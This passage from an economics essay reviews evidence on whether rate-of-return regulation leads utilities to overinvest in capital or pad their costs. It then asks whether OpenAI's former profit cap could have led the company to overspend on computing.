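Courville (1974), Spann (1974) and Petersen, in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975), each used a different method, and all three reported overcapitalization. Petersen worked out that costs and capital's share of them should both rise as the allowed return falls toward the cost of capital, which is the pattern in the table above. Boyes also tested for the effect, but rejected it.

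McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, argued that none of the four tests had described a power station properly. They measured output as the electricity a station produced in a year, and capital as its total cost or its capacity. But a utility must also meet demand at every moment. Two stations might each produce a billion kilowatt-hours a year, one by running steadily day and night and the other by running only for the nine hours a day when demand is high. The first needs a capacity of about 114 megawatts, and the second about 300. By the tests' measures, the second station looks badly overcapitalized, even if it is the cheapest way to cover those hours.

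McKay thought that capacity was mostly irrelevant, because stations save fuel by being more efficient, not by being larger. American steam stations at the time burned between 8,000 and 14,000 British thermal units of fuel for each kilowatt-hour, so they turned between 24% and 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity. McKay thought the sensible test was whether companies had paid for more efficiency than fuel prices justified, ran a version of it, and found no evidence of a bias toward capital.

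This criticism is convincing, so the three positive results carry little weight. McKay's own result is also weak evidence, as McKay more or less concedes. A company that wanted a larger rate base could have built a station it didn't need, or built one when it could have bought power from a neighbor. It could also have chosen coal over gas because coal requires more equipment. McKay's test can't detect any of these choices. Companies also run their most efficient stations hardest, so any surplus would show up as idle old stations, but the tests looked at new ones. McKay concluded that economists would need very different data to find the effect.

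The early tests also had trouble measuring the cap. *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return* (Rothwell and Eastman, 1986) reports that most studies of electric utilities used the return a company earned as a stand-in for the return its commission allowed. The cap doesn't constrain a company that earns 6% when its commission allows 9%, so the model doesn't apply to that company.

The City lecture notes mention a more indirect sign of overcapitalization. American utilities rarely charged more at busy hours, even though doing so would have reduced the capacity they had to build. A simpler explanation is that most meters of the time couldn't record when a household used its electricity.

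### Joskow's passive regulator

In 1974, Paul Joskow wrote that he expected the Averch–Johnson effect to appear mainly when a company's costs are rising. He thought that commissions care most about avoiding complaints, and that customers complain when prices rise. A company whose costs are falling can hold its price steady and earn "virtually any rate of return", because nobody asks for a rate case. The cap doesn't bind, so the company has a strong incentive to be efficient. When costs rise, the company has to ask for higher prices, and the commission then examines its return.

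*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) compares the two theories using Ohio's seven large electric utilities, which all burned coal and answered to the same commission. The utilities seldom asked for rate cases from 1965 to 1973, at least until costs began to rise, but asked constantly from 1974 to 1982. If the commission always enforced the cap, as Averch and Johnson assumed, the waste should have been the same in both periods, whereas Joskow's theory predicts more waste in the second.

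Israilevich and Kowalewski estimated the input prices at which each company's choices would have made sense, and compared them with market prices. If a company behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, it is responding to something other than the market price. They estimated that total inefficiency averaged 66.6% in the first period and 82.6% in the second. This fits Joskow's theory and goes against Averch and Johnson's.

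The numbers are hard to believe, and Israilevich and Kowalewski acknowledged that they look too large. An earlier study by Atkinson and Halvorsen, which used a similar method, found 9% for utilities in 1970. The method also captures the combined effect of all regulation, including pollution limits and the clauses that let companies pass on fuel costs, so the inefficiency need not have come from excess capital. Much besides the frequency of rate cases also changed in 1974, just after an oil embargo had raised fuel prices.

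One of their results went against Joskow, who had expected regulation to hold back innovation most in the period of frequent rate cases. They estimated that regulation slowed technical progress by 0.64 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.44 in the second. The study covers only seven companies and compares only two periods, so it is weak evidence either way. Joskow's idea has held up better than the study, and it reappears in the recent evidence.

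### Allowed returns and capital since 1980

The best evidence that utilities respond to the allowed return comes from Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026). *Rate of return regulation revisited* found that when a commission raises a utility's return on equity by one percentage point, the utility's capital is 2% to 4% larger. Return on equity is the part of the allowed return that goes to shareholders. American utilities get about half their money from lenders, so one point on equity adds roughly half a point to *s*.

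The 5% figure that people sometimes quote from the same research comes from a 2022 draft by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis. It referred to new additions to the rate base, whereas the current figure refers to all the capital a company owns. The draft also relied on instrumental variables, a statistical technique they later rejected.

The working paper that preceded publication, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), uses every significant rate case for investor-owned electricity and gas companies from 1980 to 2022, more than 3,500 in all. For each company in each state, it measures how the return on equity changed from one rate case to the next, relative to the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. It then tests whether a company's capital grew more when its return rose more, compared with other companies at the same date.

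In the main estimate, based on about 1,300 rate cases, one extra percentage point goes with 3.4% more capital, give or take about 2.4 points. For an average company in the sample, with $8.3 billion of capital, that is about $280 million. Total operating costs did not rise, as they probably would have if the companies were simply growing.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that economists had viewed the evidence for the effect as quite weak, partly because many earlier studies were small or looked at single power stations. Their design avoids the worst problems of the 1970s tests by measuring the allowed return directly, looking at whole companies, and comparing each company with itself over time. Neither a company that has always needed a lot of capital, perhaps because it serves a mountainous area, nor a national boom in grid building can produce a false result.

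Dunkle Werner and Jarvis raise two other explanations for the link between higher returns and more capital, and they can't rule out either. A commission that wants a company to build more, to create jobs or connect wind farms, may grant a higher return so that investors will fund it. A state's commissioners may also become friendlier to the industry and approve both higher returns and more projects. The study also can't distinguish between a company building new equipment and buying existing equipment from someone else. If the company bought existing equipment, the state has no more capital than before.

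In the textbook model, a higher allowed return leads to less capital, because the company sooner reaches the point where customers won't pay enough to provide that return. The company in the table above would cut its capital by 36% if the commission raised *s* from 8% to 10%. Petersen's test looked for this pattern. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the opposite, that more generous returns go with more capital, but present this as evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect.

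The simplest way to reconcile them is to suppose that something other than demand limits how much a real utility builds. Customers will pay a somewhat higher bill for electricity, so the company's capital depends on which projects it proposes and which ones the commission approves. Proposing and defending a project takes effort, and the company will try harder when each dollar earns 3 cents above the cost of capital than when it earns half a cent above it. The backup-power example works this way. So the recent evidence supports the idea that a gap between *s* and *r* attracts capital, but not the Averch–Johnson model that made the idea famous.

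### Is the allowed return above the cost of capital?

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated the return that shareholders require with the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula that adds a premium for risk to the interest rate on safe bonds. Their central estimate is that, over the past three decades, commissions have allowed shareholders returns 2 to 5 percentage points higher than they require. On the assumptions most favorable to the utilities, the excess is 0.5 to 2 points. But those assumptions imply that utilities earned far less than investors required in the 1980s and 1990s, when they kept investing heavily, so the higher estimates are more plausible.

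Other comparisons support the same conclusion. British regulators have allowed gas and electricity companies returns up to 4 percentage points lower than American ones over the same period, and those companies still found investors. The question isn't settled in Britain, however. According to UKRN's *Cost of capital* (2026), a consultation by the network of UK regulators, a panel of the competition authority departed from the network's guidance when it ruled on water prices in March 2026.

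Part of the excess comes from timing. A utility usually decides when to ask for a new rate case, so it has a reason to file quickly when its cost of capital rises and to wait when it falls. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns do rise faster than they fall. Each extra year without a new rate case was associated with a gap about 0.14 percentage points larger. They also found that commissions often round the return to a whole number, even though a fraction of a point is worth millions of dollars.

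### When power stations left the rate base

Cicala studied a case in which regulators unintentionally gave utilities room to add capital. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several American states made electricity companies sell their power stations, which then had to compete with one another. The companies kept their long-distance transmission lines and local distribution networks, which stayed under rate-of-return regulation. Generating costs fell, but customers' bills mostly didn't.

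Cicala's *Restructuring the Rate Base* (2025) found that companies may have spent some of the savings on the grid. Nine years after selling its power stations, the average company held $450 million (9.5%) more grid capital than it otherwise would have.

Under the revenue formula, this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's operating costs fall by $20 million a year and its allowed return is 8%. It can add $250 million to its rate base and earn an extra $20 million a year without changing its price, leaving depreciation aside. If commissions worry mainly about price increases, as Joskow thought, they will allow this. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found a hint of the same behavior, since commissions were slightly more generous to shareholders when wholesale energy prices were low.

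Cicala's comparison covers 123 companies from 1993 to 2009, of which 44 sold power stations. It matches each seller with up to five companies of similar size within 500 miles that did not sell. In the 2022 draft, Cicala warns that this is a small sample for such a varied country, and that two neighbors of the same size may still have different needs. The sellers also had a lot of cash to reinvest after the sales, which might have led them to build even without a generous return. Competition among power stations could also have required more wires, but these would mostly be for transmission, and about $400 million of the extra $450 million went into local distribution.

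Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found the clearest increase in distribution, using different data and a different source of variation. Both studies are imperfect, but their agreement on this detail makes them more persuasive together than either would be alone. Distribution has accounted for 31% of capital spending by investor-owned electric companies since 2015, according to Berkeley Lab (2026), which cites the industry's trade association.

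### How much the extra capital costs

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns on equity have cost American customers about $7 billion a year, with a range of roughly $3 billion to $11 billion. Electricity accounts for more than four-fifths of this cost, and its share equals about 3% of investor-owned companies' revenue from electricity sales in 2019.

Overinvestment accounts for only about a seventh of that money. On the central estimate, customers would have overpaid by about $6.2 billion a year even if utilities had built nothing extra in response to their higher returns. The extra capital brings the total to $7.2 billion. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call the capital response largely a second-order effect for customers.

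The last $1 billion isn't all waste either, since new wires presumably do customers some good. Neither they nor Cicala measured how much capital a well-run grid would need. It could need more than utilities have now, because permits are hard to get and some companies profit when a shortage of transmission lines keeps out cheaper power. A generous return may lead a utility to build more than it otherwise would and still leave it with too few power lines.

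## Would a capped AI developer overinvest in computing power?

Computers are an AI developer's main capital, just as power stations and wires are an electricity company's. The developer needs them to train new models and run the models customers use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). If a profit cap led a developer to buy more computing than it needed, the waste could be very large.

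For the Averch–Johnson effect to carry over to a capped developer, five things have to be true:

1. The company earns enough for the cap to bind.
2. Using more capital raises the amount it may pay its investors.
3. The people who decide on investment gain from that.
4. The permitted return on new capital is higher than the cost of the capital.
5. Spending on computing can replace other inputs, or replace paying money out.

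All five conditions are roughly true of an electricity company whose allowed return is above its cost of capital. OpenAI's terms met only some of them. The terms gave investors a reason to supply more money, and later a reason to wait longer for their returns, but little reason to want more computers.

### Losses now, profits later

OpenAI never came close to paying its investors their full targets. In 2025, the cap's last year, it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Revenue that quarter was $10 billion. The company is on track to burn another $40 billion in cash in 2027, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45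 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026).

But a lifetime cap covers everything the company will ever distribute, so early losses don't show whether the cap will limit payouts. Investors' valuations are a better guide. OpenAI said Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion when the cap ended in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The capped claims came to $275 billion, or $330 billion if all of them had already risen by 20%. So investors expected OpenAI to distribute more, on average, than the caps would have allowed. By May 2026 they valued it at $852 billion, according to Luciano-Adams.

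This kind of average can include a high chance of total failure. Still, the cap would probably have limited returns in the scenarios that accounted for most of OpenAI's value, so the company could meet the first condition while losing $10 billion a quarter.

### Rivals a few months behind

An electricity company's customers pay for its overinvestment because they can't switch to a competitor. An AI developer's customers usually can switch, although economists and lawyers disagree about how long that will last. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, and a company with more users collects more data to improve its models with.

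Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research behind the method, but imitators don't have to repeat that research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a follower two years behind would pay an eighth of what the leader paid.

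Followers also benefit because performance rises slowly with computing power. Goldstein and Salib point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If it takes 1,000 times as much, a rival that spends a tenth of what the leader spends gets about four-fifths of the performance. Goldstein and Salib compare this with railroads, which would have had little monopoly power if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

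Schneier and Sanders go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They call the leading models "basically commodities" and doubt that their developers will ever make lasting profits, because rivals a few months behind release similar models for free.

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small beside the cost of serving users, and suggest $1 billion to train GPT-5 against perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT. This part of their case now looks weak, because staying ahead is expensive even if following may be cheap. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Figures from the same filing in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, imply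 a smaller total, but research took most of the computing on either account.

Customers also pay a lot for the best model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17 billion, even though free models were only months behind. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second, so it is much closer to steady profits than OpenAI. Its prices are under some pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth.

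A leading developer therefore has some market power, but only while it keeps spending to renew its lead. If it buys 20% more computing power than it needs, it can't add the cost to its customers' bills as an electricity company can, so it has to pay out of its profits. If its caps bind, that money comes from the residual, and the capped investors lose nothing. Competition makes a residual less likely, but it doesn't stop the developer from wasting one if it exists.

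### Investors' money as the base

If OpenAI had bought $1 billion of chips in 2024 with its own revenue, no investor's target would have changed. If Microsoft had supplied the $1 billion on the terms of its 2023 investment, Microsoft's target would have risen by $6 billion, whether OpenAI spent the money on chips or salaries.

A utility's allowed profit depends on its rate base, the plant it uses, and Averch and Johnson argued that this gives it a reason to favor capital over labor. OpenAI's cap depended instead on the money its investors had put in, so it gave the company no reason to choose computers over people. It did give investors a reason to want the company to use their money instead of its own revenue, as long as the terms were good.

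OpenAI's cap also didn't depend on whether the company owned its computers, whereas a utility earns a return only on what it owns. AI developers mostly rent their computers. Tully reports that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, while its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. If a regulator limited Anthropic to a return of 8% a year on the assets it owned, the company could earn very little and would have a strong reason to buy the chips it now rents. A utility-style cap on an AI developer could therefore produce the Averch–Johnson effect much more directly than OpenAI's cap did.

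On the other hand, a utility's rate base shrinks as its plant wears out, while OpenAI's targets did not shrink as its equipment aged. An investor who had paid for chips would have kept the same claim until OpenAI paid it in full, even though chips become outdated within a few years.

### Who gained from new money

When a utility finances a plant by selling new shares, its existing shareholders get most of the surplus. The new shareholders pay a price that gives them a return of about *r*, while the plant earns *s*, and the difference raises the value of the existing shares. Every shareholder therefore has a reason to want the company to grow.

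OpenAI's investors had separate caps. Khosla Ventures, one of the first investors, presumably had a cap of $5 billion, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 didn't raise it. Khosla gained only if the new money made OpenAI more likely to pay Khosla the full $5 billion, and investors in any company might welcome new money for the same reason.

An existing investor could raise its own target only by investing more money, as Microsoft did in 2021 and 2023. Microsoft also had an effective veto over major decisions, but it could not order more spending. OpenAI's managers and the nonprofit's board held that power, and most board members could not hold a financial stake. Employees' claims had a fixed dollar limit, which more computing would not have raised.

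So Microsoft was the only party with both some influence and a target that grew with new investment. It also sold OpenAI computing power, so it would have had a reason to want OpenAI to use a lot of it even without a cap.

### The return on new money

A utility with captive customers can be nearly certain of collecting its allowed return on a new plant. OpenAI's investors were allowed to earn a high return, but they could collect it only if the company did very well.

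Suppose, as an extreme case, that Microsoft puts another $1 billion into OpenAI on its 2023 terms and OpenAI spends it on computers that turn out to be useless. Leaving the escalator aside, Microsoft's target rises from $92 billion to $98 billion. The increase matters only after Microsoft has received the original $92 billion, which would require OpenAI to distribute at least about $180 billion in total. If distributions never reach that level, Microsoft loses the extra $1 billion. If OpenAI pays every claim in full, Microsoft collects an extra $6 billion for computers that produced nothing, and the residual shrinks by the same amount.

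With the 15% return and ten-year wait assumed earlier, Microsoft would break even on the useless computers if the chance of full payment were about 67%, or if it were 13% with the escalator. An investor who was optimistic about OpenAI could therefore profit even from a bad project, as long as the rest of the company paid for it.

This depends on the nonprofit agreeing to such terms. A utility commission sets one allowed return for all the capital it approves, whereas OpenAI negotiated a new multiple for each investment. If several investors had competed to supply the money, the multiple should have fallen until it just covered their cost of capital. But OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft, so its bargaining position was weaker.

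Microsoft also spent a lot that didn't count toward its target. According to Luciano-Adams, Satya Nadella testified to "significant capital outlay beyond the specific $13 billion" to support OpenAI's work.

### What computing can replace

The last condition is the easiest to meet. A developer can run many crude experiments instead of paying researchers to design a few good ones, or train a larger model instead of a more efficient one.

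A developer can also use computing to save time. If training costs halve every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $500 million in eight months, so a developer that trains it now pays an extra $500 million to have it eight months sooner. Anthropic made a similar choice in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has no cap, so it presumably thought the speed was worth the price.

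A developer can also spend almost any amount of cash on computing instead of paying it out to investors. An engineer can estimate how many electrical transformers a town needs, but nobody knows how much computing a developer should buy, so managers who want to delay paying investors can nearly always propose another training run.

### How an escalator can favor a poor project

OpenAI's escalator could have led to overinvestment even without the bargaining over new money. Imagine a company worth $30 billion. It has $10 billion in cash and owes its capped holders $10 billion, a claim that rises by 20% a year until the company pays it. A nonprofit owns whatever is left after that claim. The discount rate, which converts future money into today's value, is 12%.

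The company can pay the holders now, or invest the cash in a data center that earns 8% and pay them in a year. Its other assets earn 12% either way.

| | Pay now | Build, and pay in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash or data center | $10.0 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Other assets | $20.0 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Capped holders receive | $10.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Nonprofit keeps | $20.0 billion | $21.2 billion |
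| Holders' share in today's value | $10.0 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Nonprofit's share in today's value | $20.0 billion | $18.9 billion |

The holders prefer the data center, although it earns less than its cost of capital. In present value, they gain about $710 million and the nonprofit loses about $1,070 million, a net loss of about $360 million.

The data center itself does nothing for the holders. They would gain just as much if the company left the cash in a vault, or lost all of it on a failed training run, because the other assets would still cover their $12 billion. If *e* is the escalator and *r* is the discount rate, then:

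Holders' gain from a year's delay = unpaid claim × (e − r) / (1 + r)

This resembles the profit of Averch and Johnson's utility, (s − r)K, with the unpaid claim in place of capital. While a utility has to build to enlarge its base, these holders can do so by leaving their claim uncollected.

The nonprofit, by contrast, is in effect paying 20% interest on the claim, so it gains from a new project only if the project earns more than 20%. It would turn down a data center that earned 15%, even though the money costs only 12%. The company will therefore tend to invest too much if the holders are in charge and too little if the nonprofit is.

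With a fixed cap and no escalator, the holders would instead want their money immediately, however good an investment the data center was. A year's delay would reduce the present value of their $10 billion to $8.9 billion. They would be indifferent to timing only if the escalator equaled the discount rate.

The example assumes that the company will certainly be able to pay the full claim in a year. If the company might fail before then, the holders would share the risk of a bad project and would be less willing to wait. The example also assumes that the company has enough cash to pay the holders now and that they can influence its decision.

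The problem never arose at OpenAI, which had no profits to distribute while its escalator was in effect. It might have arisen later, because Microsoft could veto payments to partners. If that veto had stayed in force, Microsoft could perhaps have blocked payments to itself while its claim grew by 20% a year.

### Spending without a cap

Developers that have never had a profit cap are also spending heavily on computing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the capital spending plans of the largest technology companies, shown here beside the computing costs of OpenAI and Anthropic.

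| Company | Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Expected computing costs, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Computing costs, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Google | Planned capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Planned capital spending, 2026 | $135–145 billion |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made capital investments of $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or 121% of its operating cash flow, and raised money by selling stock and notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The shares it offered to the public are common stock (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

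Competition and the hope of very large profits are enough to explain spending on this scale. Lévesque argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic behave alike, despite their different legal structures, because AI takes so much capital that they all have to satisfy the market.

OpenAI's plans have also grown since its cap ended. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If the cap had been the main reason for its spending, removing it should have slowed the growth. This is only weak evidence that the cap wasn't the main reason, because OpenAI's revenue was rising quickly and ordinary stock may have made it easier to raise money. Google and Meta also raised their 2026 plans during the year.

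The table can't show the effect of a profit cap, because none of the four companies had one in 2026. The amounts also measure different things. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so their figures are the cost of using computers for a year or a quarter. Google and Meta buy machines and buildings that will last for several years, partly for search, advertising and social media. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. Adding the two companies' figures together would therefore count some of the same computers twice.

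Anthropic spent a little under half its revenue on computing in the second quarter. OpenAI's expected computing spending of $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. This gap is weak evidence about the effects of OpenAI's former capped structure, because its business has relied more than Anthropic's on consumers, many of whom use ChatGPT for free.

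A good test would cover many capped companies whose caps changed at different times, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's study of utilities did. If OpenAI's cap had an effect as small as the 3.4% they found, nobody could detect it in an industry whose four biggest spenders increased their capital spending by 84% in a year, by Fitzgerald's count.

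## Cost padding

A company under a profit cap can waste money without buying any capital. Cost padding means letting costs rise, or taking benefits that count as costs, because the savings would go to someone else. If a utility's managers do the unpleasant work of finding a way to spend $10 million a year less on wages, its commission will eventually lower its prices to pass that amount on to customers.

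In the Averch–Johnson model, a capped company never wastes labor because its shareholders want only profit and can always use a saved dollar to support more capital. Padding becomes likely when one of these assumptions fails, either because the company has run out of projects its commission will approve or because its managers want something besides profit.

### Slack, staff and thick carpets

The simplest kind of padding is slack. Renegotiating a contract or closing a half-empty depot takes effort and makes enemies, so managers who are under no pressure put it off. The economist Harvey Leibenstein called this X-inefficiency in 1966. Nobody pockets anything, but the company's costs stay higher than they could be.

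Managers may also want particular expenses for their own sake, which the economist Oliver Williamson called expense preference. A manager with a large department has more status, a lighter workload and more people to promote. *Regulation as a System of Incentives* (Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes how two economists applied the idea to utilities. The managers in Crew and Kleindorfer's model value both profit and spending on staff, so they give up some profit to employ more people than the work requires.

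Shareholders would normally object to this. But Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, pointed out that the owners of a company at its profit limit have no reason to object, and may join in. They can't take any more profit as money, but they can take it as perquisites, meaning benefits that the company pays for. In their words, "inefficiency" becomes "a free good", because the owners would earn the same permitted profit without it.

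Alchian and Kessel expected utilities to offer longer vacations, safer jobs and larger expense accounts than competitive companies, and to donate more to charity. As a test, they proposed comparing managers' office rugs with their rugs at home. For managers with the same salary, the office rug should be thicker relative to the home rug at a utility than at a competitive company.

Alchian and Kessel's only test was about hiring. An employer who turns away good applicants because they are Jewish loses profit, but loses less if a cap would have taken the extra profit anyway. In a sample of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% were Jewish. Alchian and Kessel regarded transportation, communications, utilities, finance, insurance and real estate as relatively monopolized, and fewer than 18% of the 74 graduates who worked in those industries were Jewish. The gap is much too large to be due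 to chance, but it is weak evidence about profit caps. Employers in those industries may have been more prejudiced for other reasons, and some of the industries, such as real estate and stockbroking, had no cap resembling a utility's.

Alchian and Kessel published in the same year as Averch and Johnson but came to nearly the opposite conclusion about investment. They thought a company that could lose money on a new plant, but could not keep an unusually large profit from it, would not build until the authorities demanded more capacity. Averch and Johnson assumed that the allowed return was safely above the cost of capital, which makes building attractive, whereas Alchian and Kessel treated it as only a ceiling on a risky investment.

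### The share of a saved dollar

All these kinds of padding depend on how much of a saved dollar the decision-maker keeps. Suppose that the person who runs a company also owns it. A dollar spent on office comforts is worth *v* to them, and they keep a share *k* of any dollar the company saves. They will buy the comforts if:

v > k

The owner of an uncapped company keeps each dollar of profit, so *k* is 1 (ignoring taxes). If a dollar spent on comforts is worth 40 cents to them (*v* = 0.4), they take the profit instead. If a cap lowers *k* to 0.18, they choose the comforts, and 60 cents of value is lost. *v* is usually below 1 because someone who received the dollar in cash could spend it on anything, including the same comforts.

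Most managers own only a small part of their company. A manager who holds 1% of the shares keeps about a cent of each dollar saved, even without a profit cap, so something else has to restrain spending. Czamanski and colleagues list the usual restraints: competitors, the threat of a takeover, the managers' own career prospects and the need to raise money from investors. A profit cap weakens the takeover threat in particular, because a buyer who cut costs could not keep the savings. It also gives shareholders less reason to monitor the managers.

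The regulator is supposed to take over the job of keeping costs down, but struggles to. Alchian and Kessel noted that a commission has no competing company to compare a monopoly with, and that its staff gain even less from a saving than shareholders do. According to Netz (1998), a survey of price regulation, operating expenses are "typically non-controversial" in rate cases, and commissions use their power to reject imprudent costs mostly on capital projects.

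Unnoticed padding can use up everything the cap was supposed to save customers. When a commission limited the profit of the heating company described earlier to $80 million, the price fell from $5 to $4.40. But if the managers let costs rise from $360 million to $420 million and the commission accepts the increase, the price goes back to $5. Customers then pay as much as they would have paid an uncapped monopoly, and shareholders get $60 million a year less because that money goes to staff, suppliers and comforts.

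In theoretical work, Czamanski and colleagues concluded that a commission should push the allowed return down if it can detect all waste. If it can't, it has to leave the company some profit to lose, and cutting the return beyond a certain point does more harm than good. They also warned that nobody fully knew how much padding there was or what it cost.

### Regulatory lag

A utility can keep a saving until the next rate case, which gives it some reason to be careful with money. Suppose that it finds a permanent saving of $1 million a year just after a rate case, and that the next one is three years away. With a discount rate of 7%, the saving is worth $14.3 million today. The company keeps the first three years, which are worth $2.6 million, or about 18%. In general, if *T* is the number of years until prices next change and *r* is the discount rate:

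Share kept = 1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T

| Years until prices change | Share of a permanent saving that the company keeps |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 49% |

Many savings require spending money first. A company might have to pay for new software or severance before it can run with fewer people. If the commission won't reimburse that expense, a company with a three-year lag will spend at most $2.6 million on a change worth $14.3 million.

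Lag also affects when a company cuts costs. If it thinks of the saving one year before a rate case and acts at once, it keeps $0.9 million. If it waits until the new prices are in place, it keeps three years of savings, worth about $2.5 million today. So it waits, and customers pay for another three years of unnecessary costs.

The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that many utilities cut costs between rate cases to keep the profits, according to Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2014). Paul Joskow's 1974 account of passive commissions implies that the lag between rate cases can last for years when a utility's costs are falling.

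*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) reads Joskow more cautiously, as finding that regulatory lag generally had a limited effect except when costs were rising quickly. In those periods, a utility waiting for a price increase earns less than the cap allows, so its shareholders keep every dollar it saves. Alchian and Kessel had likewise predicted that inflation would force utilities to give up some of their comforts.

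When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, rate cases could not keep up, so many commissions removed the lag for fuel, a very large cost, by letting utilities pass changes in fuel costs on to customers automatically. This protected the utilities from bankruptcy, but it also meant they kept almost none of any saving on fuel.

### Staff and maintenance at power stations

If utilities pad their costs, those costs should fall when owners start keeping the savings. The restructuring described earlier, in which about half the states decided to make power stations compete, made it possible to test this.

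Fabrizio and colleagues studied large fossil-fuel power stations using data from 1981 to 1999. They asked whether stations in the restructuring states began to use fewer workers and spend less on everything except fuel, while producing the same amount of electricity. They counted the effect from the first formal hearings on restructuring, because a company that expects competition has good reason to prepare.

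Employment fell by about 3% and nonfuel spending by about 5% relative to investor-owned stations in other states. The reductions were about 6% and 12% relative to stations owned by governments and cooperatives, which restructuring mostly did not affect.

A simpler calculation had put the reduction in nonfuel spending at 9% instead of 5%. It did not account for how a broken boiler makes a station spend more on repairs and produce less electricity. Fabrizio and colleagues corrected for this by using statewide electricity demand, which doesn't depend on whether any one boiler is working.

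The smaller estimates may be too low, because utilities in the other states also held hearings and may have cut costs in case their states restructured too. The larger ones compare investor-owned stations with smaller and newer ones, which makes them less precise. The restructuring states may also have had more waste to cut, since their stations had more employees per megawatt in 1985, long before anyone proposed competition.

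Even the larger estimates are modest as a share of total operating costs. Fuel makes up about 80% of a station's operating costs, so a 5% saving on the rest is about 1% of the total. Restructuring also let owners keep their savings and exposed them to rivals at the same time, and the study can't separate these effects. That makes it harder to apply to AI, because a capped developer would already have rivals.

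### Buying coal

Fuel was the larger expense, and the one utilities had the least reason to control. Cicala compared power stations that stayed under regulation with similar stations nearby that companies had to sell or transfer to unregulated affiliates. The stations that left regulation paid 12% less for coal than they otherwise would have, but no less for natural gas.

Cicala attributed the difference to what a regulator can see. Gas is the same everywhere and trades at public prices, so a commission can easily tell when a utility has overpaid. Utilities buy coal under confidential contracts, shipping costs depend on the route, and each station needs coal that suits its boilers, so a manager can nearly always find a reason why a particular station has to pay more.

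Part of the 12% was waste rather than just extra profit for mining companies. The stations that left regulation switched to mines with thicker seams closer to the surface, where producing the same coal took about 25% less labor. In states with a coal industry, they also bought about 25% more of their coal from other states. This suggests that some of the earlier overpayment protected local mining jobs, which is more a political problem than a lack of effort. In total, the cheaper coal saved about $1 billion a year.

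The 12% figure has not held up well. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the 2015 journal article in a comment also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, using methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Their estimate was less than half as large, and they could not rule out an effect of zero. The extreme cases included the stations of one company that had renegotiated its coal contracts before anyone had begun to discuss restructuring.

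In a 2021 reply, Cicala accepted that the stations with the most expensive fuel strongly influenced the average. These stations had long-term contracts at high prices and, by Cicala's account, paid market prices only after deregulation. Both coal and gas stations cut what they paid for fuel by about as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbors.

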